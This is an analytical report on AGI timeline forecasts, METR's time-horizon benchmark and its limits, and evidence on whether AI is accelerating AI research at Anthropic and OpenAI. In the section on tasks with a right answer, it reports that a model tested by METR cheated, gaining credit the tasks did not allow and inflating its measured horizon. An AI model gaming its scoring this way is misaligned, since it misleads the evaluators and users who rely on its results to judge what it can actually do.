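By November their assessment had changed. Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR is right about Anthropic, AI is speeding up research as much as the scenario predicted for five months later. Their earlier grade covered many kinds of prediction, while this one rests on METR's estimate for one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues were also grading their own predictions, although they published the result that counted against them.

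The same group has changed its dates substantially. Its December 2025 model put the automated coder in May 2031, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), but the group now expects a more advanced milestone in 2027. Large revisions are reasonable when the evidence changes a lot, but they suggest that major new evidence could move the date again, in either direction.

### How the question and the sample shape the answer

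AI Impacts asks its timing questions in two ways. Some respondents give the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of happening, and others give the chance that it will happen by a given year. Both should produce the same forecast, but answers to the second question tend to imply later dates, perhaps because people hesitate to put a high probability on any particular year. AI Impacts combines both sets of answers, which balances the effect but doesn't show which set is closer to the truth.

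The choice of respondents matters at least as much. AI Impacts thinks its survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it drew its invitees from. Only 10% of the people invited replied. Grace, who led all four rounds, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings. An analysis of the 2023 round found that most groups had replied at similar rates, which makes it less likely that only enthusiasts or worriers answered but can't correct for people who were never invited.

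AI insiders expect much faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults and found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present job by then. Anthropic's staff may be better informed, because they use the best models all day, sometimes before anyone else. But people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, or to join the AI safety community. When 59 people from that community answered a survey before a summit in February 2026, their median forecast for AGI was 2033.

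Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to choose between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030. Klement (2026), in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, notes that the four groups gave rather similar answers on average, with superforecasters somewhat more cautious, but that people within each group disagreed widely.

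### Forecasts that nobody can score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about a fifth of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Sarma and colleagues, in their assessment of forecasting methods for RAND, stress that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check. AGI will presumably arrive only once, so there will never be many. So far, the only AGI forecasts anyone could score are those whose deadlines have passed, and these could only have erred by being too early, so the record will favour sceptics for as long as AGI has not arrived.

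Accuracy on nearer-term questions is only partial evidence that a forecaster can predict general intelligence. Superforecasters skilled at forecasting elections still failed to predict the Olympiad result, and someone who predicts next year's benchmark scores well might still be wrong about what those scores mean.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. If investors believe that AGI is two years away, they pay for more data centres and bring it closer. If governments believe it, they may restrict development, and the delay might make the forecast wrong. Sarma and colleagues suggest asking conditional questions, such as how the date would change under a given policy. The answers would be harder to score, but a minister would find them more useful than a single predicted year.

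They also treat the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power as stronger evidence than any one method gives. The methods are less independent than that implies. Metaculus users read *AI 2027*, *AI 2027* draws on METR's work, and survey respondents see the same product launches as everyone else. The agreement is good evidence that opinion has moved, but weaker evidence that each method has independently found reason to expect earlier dates.

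### Why informed groups differ by twenty years

Metaculus gives the clearest measure of how much a definition changes a forecast, because much the same crowd answered both of its questions on the same site. The forecast date for its harder definition is four years later than for its easier one. The forecasts from AI Impacts' two questions are 56 years apart, a gap that its researchers cannot fully explain.

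Definitions don't explain the largest disagreements, though, because the harder milestones have the earlier forecasts. HLMI requires AI to beat people at every task, including physical ones, while the panel's AGI covers only desk work. Yet the researchers AI Impacts surveyed put HLMI in 2042, eight years before the panel's date for AGI, and they answered 16 months before the panel did. The AI Futures Project's milestone is also harder than the panel's, since it requires AI to match top experts and not just the 90th percentile. The project gives it a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, while the panel's answers imply at most a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. The panel's conditions on price, public availability and majority agreement might add a few years, and the project assumes no deliberate slowdown, but these differences are far too small to explain the gap.

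The age of the data matters most for the AI Impacts survey, whose median moved five years earlier between the 2023 and 2024 rounds. If it kept moving at that rate, it would now be about 2032, the same as for Metaculus's harder question. Nobody knows whether it has kept moving that fast, but the October answers to Cybernews suggest that researchers' expectations have changed a lot. The same rate would move the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 2050 only about three years earlier, still some 15 years after Metaculus's.

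Part of the 15-year gap comes from Metaculus's narrow tests, which a system could pass without being able to do most jobs. The rest, probably ten years or more, is real disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often disagree widely about when AGI will come. The panel saw the time-horizon results that helped persuade the AI Futures Project to bring its dates forward in April, and still answered 2050. Its members evidently doubt that success on such tests means AI will soon be able to do a professional's whole job.

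## Whether success on longer test tasks carries over to real work

Most forecasts of AGI by 2028 rely in part on a METR chart that tracks how long a task the best AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it. That length grew from a few minutes in 2023 to about a working week by the autumn of 2026. If it keeps growing at recent rates, and if success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary jobs, AI could be doing years of skilled work unaided by the end of 2028. Critics dispute both conditions.

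### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, set out the method:

1. METR assembles software and reasoning tasks that take people anything from a few seconds to more than 16 hours.
2. People with the right expertise do the tasks while METR times them.
3. AI models attempt the same tasks, and a program scores each attempt.
4. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.
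5. METR reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the model's time horizon. It does the same at 80%.

The curve is logistic, meaning that it falls smoothly from near 100% to near zero:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero, so P is 50%. Because the formula uses a logarithm, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor, whether the task grows from one hour to two or from one day to two.

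The hours describe how hard a task is for people, and the model may finish much faster. METR's summary of the paper (2025) reports that the time a task takes people was a good predictor of whether a model would succeed. It suggests this is because AI agents have more trouble stringing many steps together than with any single step.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
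| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Wide |

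The first five rows come from METR (2026), which re-tested older models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks in January. In March METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, so the later of those five are probably a little high. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 and its interval come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR's first estimate was about 14.5 hours. Lee also quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

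METR can locate a model's 50% point only if the model fails plenty of tasks, and by 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models failed. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. With so few tasks, one extra success changes the estimate a lot, so METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable. The human times for long tasks are also poorly supported, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

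In an independent reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

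The growth rate depends on the period and on the tasks. METR's January data give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. On the older set of tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered GPT-4's horizon by 35% to 57%, depending on the version, and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the measured growth between them was faster. METR thinks the new set is better, but admits that it chose the tasks without a rigid rule.

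### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, gives results from harder tests that include more open-ended and much longer tasks. Its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

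Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers judged none of the tests useful. In another, they graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, quotes no forecaster in reply, but reports that Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the failures.

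### Where the trend leads by the end of 2028

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, which leaves 1,060 days, or some 35 months, to the end of 2028. If its 12-hour horizon is the starting point, then

horizon at the end of 2028 = 12 hours × 2^(1,060 / doubling time in days)

| Doubling time | Period it fits | Doublings | Horizon at the end of 2028 | In working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
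| 7 months | Since 2019 | 5.0 | About 380 hours | Over two months |
| 4 months | Roughly, since 2023 | 8.7 | About 5,000 hours | Two and a half years |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 11.9 | About 46,000 hours | 23 years |

All three rates come from the same chart, yet the highest answer is about 120 times the lowest. The starting point matters less, but it still matters considerably. Opus 4.6's interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range that would take a model 15 months to cover at one doubling every four months.

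OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 210 days after Opus 4.6 came out. In that time, 12 hours would grow to about 24, 40 or 62 hours at the three rates. The November result was a working week, or 40 hours, so the four-month trend has fit best so far. This is only one second-hand figure from a different set of tasks, but it suggests that growth had not already slowed.

The task length that would amount to AGI is harder to determine. Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI can complete several-week software projects unaided, governments should revise any plan that assumes AGI will arrive late. All three trends reach 120 hours, or three working weeks, by early 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo's requirement for an automated coder is much higher, at a year of skilled work, or about 2,000 hours. The 89-day trend reaches that in November 2027, the four-month trend in July 2028 and the seven-month trend in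 the spring of 2030.

Success on METR's tasks, however long, would not be enough by itself to show that a model is AGI, because they mostly involve software and AGI has to be general. In many jobs, length isn't the main difficulty. A family doctor's day consists largely of ten-minute consultations, but a model with a ten-minute horizon could still be useless at them if it had never learned to examine a patient or was wrong half the time.

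### Success at 50%, 80% and 99%

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's time horizon on METR's older tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% figure was a record, but the 80% figure was about the same as for earlier models.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, makes this his main objection to the chart. He points out that METR publishes nothing at 95% or 99%, where many employers would want to look. The fitted curve gives a rough idea of what they would find. Going from 50% to 80% shortens Opus 4.5's horizon by 3.4 halvings. On the same curve, 95% takes about 7.3 halvings:

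289 minutes / 2^7.3 ≈ 2 minutes

At a 99% success rate, the estimated horizon is a few seconds. These figures are extrapolations into a part of the curve where a few badly scored tasks could greatly distort the estimates, so they are not measurements of reliability. But a model with a five-hour horizon can clearly still fail often on short tasks.

People who expect AGI soon can answer that stricter standards only delay the same growth. Even Nathan Witkin, a harsh critic of the chart, accepts that the horizon at 80% success has grown at a similar rate to the one at 50%. If so, Opus 4.5's gap of 3.4 doublings between the two amounts to a delay of about 14 months on the four-month trend. Although short by most standards, that delay is long for a forecast of 2028. METR measured Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3.1 hours in March 2026. Extending that for 33 months on the four-month trend gives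 about 940 hours, less than half a working year, compared with two and a half years at 50%.

ShellBench, a new test built from records of how people use AI agents, measures consistency more directly. Agents work through emails, calendars, receipts and out-of-date information, and do each task three times under identical conditions. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra had the best score, but succeeded on all three runs for fewer than half of the tasks. In one test, 79.5% of the time, agents overlooked a child who needed collecting from school. Most adults manage these tasks, which are close to what Legg's minimal AGI would have to do.

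### Tasks with a right answer

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated, gaining credit in ways that the tasks did not allow. Its time horizon then depended on how METR counted those attempts:

- about 11 hours if they count as failures
- about 71 hours if METR leaves them out
- over 270 hours if they count as successes

METR considers none of these figures robust. The first is the most useful to an employer, because a worker who fakes the result hasn't done the job, but it may understate what the model could have done honestly. The spread between the figures comes entirely from a scoring rule, and it equals about 18 months of growth on the four-month trend.

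Automatic scoring makes cheating possible and also limits what METR can test. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. A program must be able to mark the answers, which leaves little room for judgement. The model never has to coordinate or compete with anyone. Few tasks penalize mistakes or require the model to use a limited resource well. Witkin also objects that METR timed too few people, too many of them from its own network. He concludes that the chart provides almost no information about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

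That goes too far. Models with longer horizons have also been better at real programming, and a test that ranks models correctly is useful even if its units are doubtful. But Witkin is right about the units. Lee notes that in an office it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, the goal can change halfway, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. A twelve-hour METR task leaves out most of that. METR said in 2025 that models that did well on its tests still could not reliably work as remote executive assistants.

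### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

The best evidence on real work comes from AI companies' records of how agents perform on tasks their own researchers give them. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technologist Ramez Naam uses such records to argue that the forecasters' charts are "badly misleading". He estimates that agents' horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure would be lower without his adjustment for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. The horizons that forecasters infer from general capability scores are 33 times his figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

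OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports how often agents finished tasks without human help, grouped by how long each task would take a person. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

These four numbers are enough for a rough check on Naam, using METR's kind of curve. The log-odds of success are ln(P / (1 − P)), and on a logistic curve they fall by the same amount with each doubling of task length. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two groups, the October log-odds are −0.16 and −0.62, a fall of 0.46 per doubling. The 50% point has log-odds of zero and the 80% point has 1.39, so

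50% horizon ≈ 2.8 hours / 2^(0.16 / 0.46) ≈ 2.2 hours

80% horizon ≈ 2.8 hours / 2^(1.55 / 0.46) ≈ 16 minutes

The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes and 13 minutes.

Naam's estimate of the level therefore looks about right, but his claim about growth depends on the success rate he chose. At 80%, the horizon rose by only about 30% in seven months. At 50%, it rose from 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months, which is fairly close to METR's trend. The 80% result is also less reliable, because it requires extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group. Both results compare March with October, while Naam compares June with October.

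Google's figure comes from Naam's reading of a chart that Google released with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers a single period, so the figure supports the level but not the trend.

Part of the gap between the companies' tasks and METR's comes from how people count hours. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and someone who knows the code well can be up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges this and argues that his gap is larger. But a full tenfold difference would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold, which human intervention and messier tasks could plausibly explain. If the difference is only twofold, most of the gap remains.

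Changes in the mix of tasks also make the success rate harder to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers changed which tasks they delegated, which may explain some of the improvement. The change could also hide improvement, because if people hand over harder tasks as models improve, the success rate can stay level while ability grows. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* found in OpenAI's earlier data that researchers were giving agents more complex work, though high-level planning by agents stayed rare.

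Success also varies widely by type of work:

| Work given to agents at OpenAI | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing software that runs finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports most of these rates. The order is surprising because coding, where AI does best on tests, comes last here. A test program starts from a clean folder, whereas OpenAI's software has to fit a large system that many people depend on. Some of the higher rates may also be overstated, since a flawed summary is easier to accept than code that doesn't run, and TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

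### What the forecasters can answer

Neither METR nor the AI Futures Project appears to have replied directly to Naam. METR already concedes his main point about judgement in its November results, and Naam credits *AI 2027* with having warned that real tasks might be much harder than test tasks. In one of the charts Naam considers misleading, Benjamin Todd estimated that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, and METR's new tests gave about the same figure. The charts have predicted METR's results rather well.

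The forecast that Lifland and colleagues published ten days before METR's update rests mainly on how much AI already speeds up research, not on time horizons. Naam's figures therefore leave much of its evidence unaffected, but they do make its conclusion harder to believe. To produce a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, a company would have to go within 14 months from agents that finish about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone to a system that can replace its whole research staff.

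Unaided success may be the wrong measure, though. An agent that fails two tasks in three can still save a researcher time if its failures are easy to spot and waste little time. In an internal poll at OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having both a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), said the company had achieved its goal of building an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because a system can fit that description and still fail most tasks of that length.

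The lower starting point greatly reduces the task lengths projected for 2028. If they doubled every four months for 26 months from October 2026, OpenAI's 2.2 hours at 50% success would become about 200 hours, and its 16 minutes at 80% would become about 24 hours. Agents could then complete three days of a researcher's work 80% of the time and five weeks of it half the time. They would transform many offices, but they could not be left to run a department.

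### A measurement that could settle it

METR has tried an alternative measure, the "expenditure horizon", which it introduced in July 2026. This is the amount of money with which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that amount, and the person is cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had been improving since 2024. METR's very uncertain estimate is that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and the best model, Opus 4.8, achieved a gain of about 1.5%. The measure's advantages are that it gives partial credit and includes the cost of experiments, but the task can still be scored with a stopwatch.

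Settling the dispute would require measuring ordinary work the same way over time. An outside group could draw a random sample of tasks from several companies, including some that don't involve software, before anyone knew which ones AI could do. The group would time people who already know the work as they did the tasks. Successive models would then attempt the same tasks, and experts would judge the work without knowing whether a person or a model had done it. The group would publish results at the 50%, 80% and 95% success levels, along with the time people spent checking and correcting. Keeping the sample fixed would remove the doubt about changing tasks that affects OpenAI's figures, but the group would have to keep the sample secret so that developers couldn't train on it.

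A year would probably be enough to tell the two views apart. If the 80% horizon on real research tasks doubles every four months, OpenAI's figure of 16 minutes will rise to a little over two hours by October 2027. If it keeps growing at the pace of March to October 2026, it will be about 25 minutes.

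## Whether AI can speed up AI research enough to matter by 2028

AI agents that save researchers time bring better models sooner, and better models help more with the next round of research. Forecasters who expect general intelligence by 2028 rely on this feedback loop to turn today's unreliable agents into the systems they predict. The dispute is over whether the loop is strong enough to overcome what slows a field as it advances: good ideas get harder to find, and testing them takes scarce computing power.

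Anthropic divides its history into stages. Until 2023 its staff wrote code by hand. They then copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they let agents edit whole files. Agents now run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, which the company calls "closing the loop" and dates "20XX", models build and train their successors.

### A model of the loop

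Economists often describe research as a race between effort and rising difficulty. For AI, let A be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. Its growth rate, g, is

g = k × L^α × C^(1−α) × A^(−β)

where

- L is research labour, counting people and AI together
- C is the compute available for experiments
- α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour relative to compute
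- β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves
- k is a constant that sets the overall pace

Better AI feeds back into progress by doing more of the research, which raises L. Suppose each 1% improvement in A adds θ% to research labour. If experiment compute stays fixed, g is proportional to A^(αθ − β). Progress accelerates if αθ is greater than β, because each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If αθ is less than β, progress slows unless the developer keeps adding compute.

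*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that weights labour at 0.55 and compute at 0.45. If AI that is twice as good does twice as much research, θ is 1, and the line between accelerating and slowing progress is at β = 0.55. With β at 0.4, each doubling of A takes about 10% less time than the one before, and with β at 0.7, about 11% more. Nobody has measured β or θ well enough to say which side of the line AI research is on.

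Even if the loop accelerates, it may do so too slowly to matter by 2028. If the first doubling takes eight months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the software doubles about 3.4 times in two years, compared with three times at a steady pace. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion in 2027 require a much stronger effect. They usually assume that θ rises steeply once AI can do whole research projects, because until then people have to do the parts that AI can't.

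### When only the coding gets faster

Suppose coding takes 40% of research time and AI makes it ten times faster. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the whole speeds up by

1 / (0.60 + 0.40 / 10) = 1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56 times

Even instant coding would raise this only to 1.67, because the researcher would still have to choose an idea, wait for the experiment and interpret the result.

That calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mixture of work. When code takes less effort to write, they may use more of it, for example by writing a simulation in place of an expensive experiment. If coding and other work can replace each other to a moderate degree, a standard formula gives a speedup of 10^0.4, or about 2.5 times. The true speedup is probably between the two estimates, which differ widely because of an assumption that few forecasts state.

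The amount of code AI writes is a weak measure of how much it speeds up AI research. Benzinga (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems. But AI tends to write longer programs than people do for the same purpose, and some of the extra code is for projects that nobody would have bothered with before.

Speeding up researchers doesn't speed up AI progress by the same amount, because part of each new model's improvement comes from more training compute, which doesn't grow faster when staff work faster. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimated that speeding up the staff fourfold would make overall progress only about 1.75 times as fast. He guessed, with low confidence, that AI had sped up the staff by about 1.55 times.

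### What METR measured at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked inside Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 staff and studied the company's records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and spending on agents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that the current pace on well-specified tasks is twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

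The main public evidence is a single index, Anthropic's version of one from Epoch AI, which combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast that number rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

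Estimates of the acceleration depend heavily on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three that finished training between July and October. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* acknowledges that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace.

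The result also depends on the analyst's choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Naam similarly argues that much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with the leaders.

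### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that figure very uncertain. It arrived at the figure partly by ruling out other explanations. METR is confident that Anthropic had not begun to increase its training compute faster than before, and it found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace. It also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

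The surveys are the weakest part of this evidence, although their numbers are the most dramatic.

| Model | How much more productive Anthropic's staff said it made them |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2 times (median) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | 4 times (geometric mean) |
| Claude Mythos 5, mid-2026 | About 6 times |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times |

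The first two figures come from Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He doubts they are that large because, in a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

METR treated the October answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls, and staff had put little effort into them. Even if one person works faster, the company may not speed up by the same amount, because that person may then wait longer for computing time or a colleague's decision. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR asked for larger samples and more detailed answer options.

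Outsiders can't check the rest because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

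METR says its estimate could be too high because the index mostly covers tasks that a program can check, where AI improves fastest, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It says the estimate could also be too low because some growth rates rose again shortly before the assessment ended, and because the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was in practice.

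### From twice as fast to 1.7 times

For their forecast, Lifland and colleagues needed only the acceleration caused by AI, which they put at 1.7 times the historical pace. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same number. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would make progress 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times as fast. If the causes multiply instead of adding, the result is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

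They stress that a 1.7-fold overall speed-up takes much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. By Greenblatt's conversion, AI must speed up the staff almost fourfold to produce it. *AI 2027* did not forecast that much help until about April 2027, so they put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario.

Tadepalli thinks 80% is too high. If AI made researchers faster, he argues, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments as well, or they would have run out of capacity to test their ideas. Suppose it increased labour and experiment compute in step. In the formula with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, labour then accounts for 55% of their joint effect, so AI's share of the acceleration becomes

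0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44

That agrees with his conclusion that AI accounts for less than half. The speed-up from AI alone would be about 1.36 times (2^0.44) instead of 1.7.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because training a model and running experiments are different uses of chips. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who also found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from AI.

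How to divide the credit between AI and compute is partly a matter of definition. If Anthropic bought more experiment compute only because AI let its researchers use it, AI in a sense caused the whole acceleration. The division matters more for forecasts, because a company can copy an AI researcher as often as it likes but needs chips to run each copy. The more of the past year's acceleration came from extra compute, the more progress over the next two years will depend on how much compute developers can buy.

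### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about automation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, so an error in Claude's judgement could affect both the work and the measurement. The index also doesn't measure how much faster the research went, and a company could hand over a quarter of its tasks and gain little if they were the easy ones.

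Projections from the index depend on the curve chosen, because its two readings, 1% and 26% six months apart, fit many curves. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A straight line through the two readings reaches 90% at about the end of November 2027. An S-shaped curve, of the kind that often describes how a new technology replaces an old one, reaches 90% in February 2027. Neither curve allows for the last tasks being harder to automate than the first.

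Since claiming to have built an automated "research intern", OpenAI has reportedly gone further and rated Astra 6.2 "High" for AI self-improvement in the model's November 2026 system card. "High" is the first of two warning levels in the company's safety rules. In 2025, OpenAI defined it to mean that the model helps every researcher about as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. The internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest model to such an engineer follows that definition closely.

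A "High" rating therefore means the model is a very useful assistant. The next level, "Critical", requires fully automated AI research, or sustained progress in which each generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The gap between the two levels is very large, and a company could be anywhere in it.

### Findings that point the other way

Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than METR's. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It was less confident of this than before, because its models had begun to score near the top of its most concrete tests. In September it still reported no sustained doubling of its research speed.

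The private version of the August report was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes its central estimate as just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. In the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the company had already passed two. METR calculated from the document's figures that one indicator implied 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

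Cunningham and colleagues judged the feedback loop "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration. In his September 2026 essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Naam objected that OpenAI's newly published monthly figures for how often its agents completed real research tasks looked flat from January to July. OpenAI's November figures no longer look flat, although growth at an 80% success rate remains slow.

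*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested whether AI could do research from start to finish. The researchers gave agents the questions behind two papers meant for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering and wrote up their results, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result.

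Two papers are a tiny sample, and people who have spent months on a question may be strict judges of a rival answer. Stronger models have also come out since. The failure is still informative because the agents succeeded at the engineering. They could carry out research but did not produce work that experts in the subject would accept, as one would expect from the bottleneck example when AI is much better at coding than at the rest of the job.

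### Whether METR's estimate overturns them

The estimates look less contradictory once their comparisons stand next to each other.

| When, in 2026 | Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Speed of research with AI, compared with the same research without it | Less than 2 |
| September | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as thezvi reports it | Speed-up at Anthropic | At least 1.5 |
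| Autumn | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Growth of its index, compared with its earlier growth | 1.7 |
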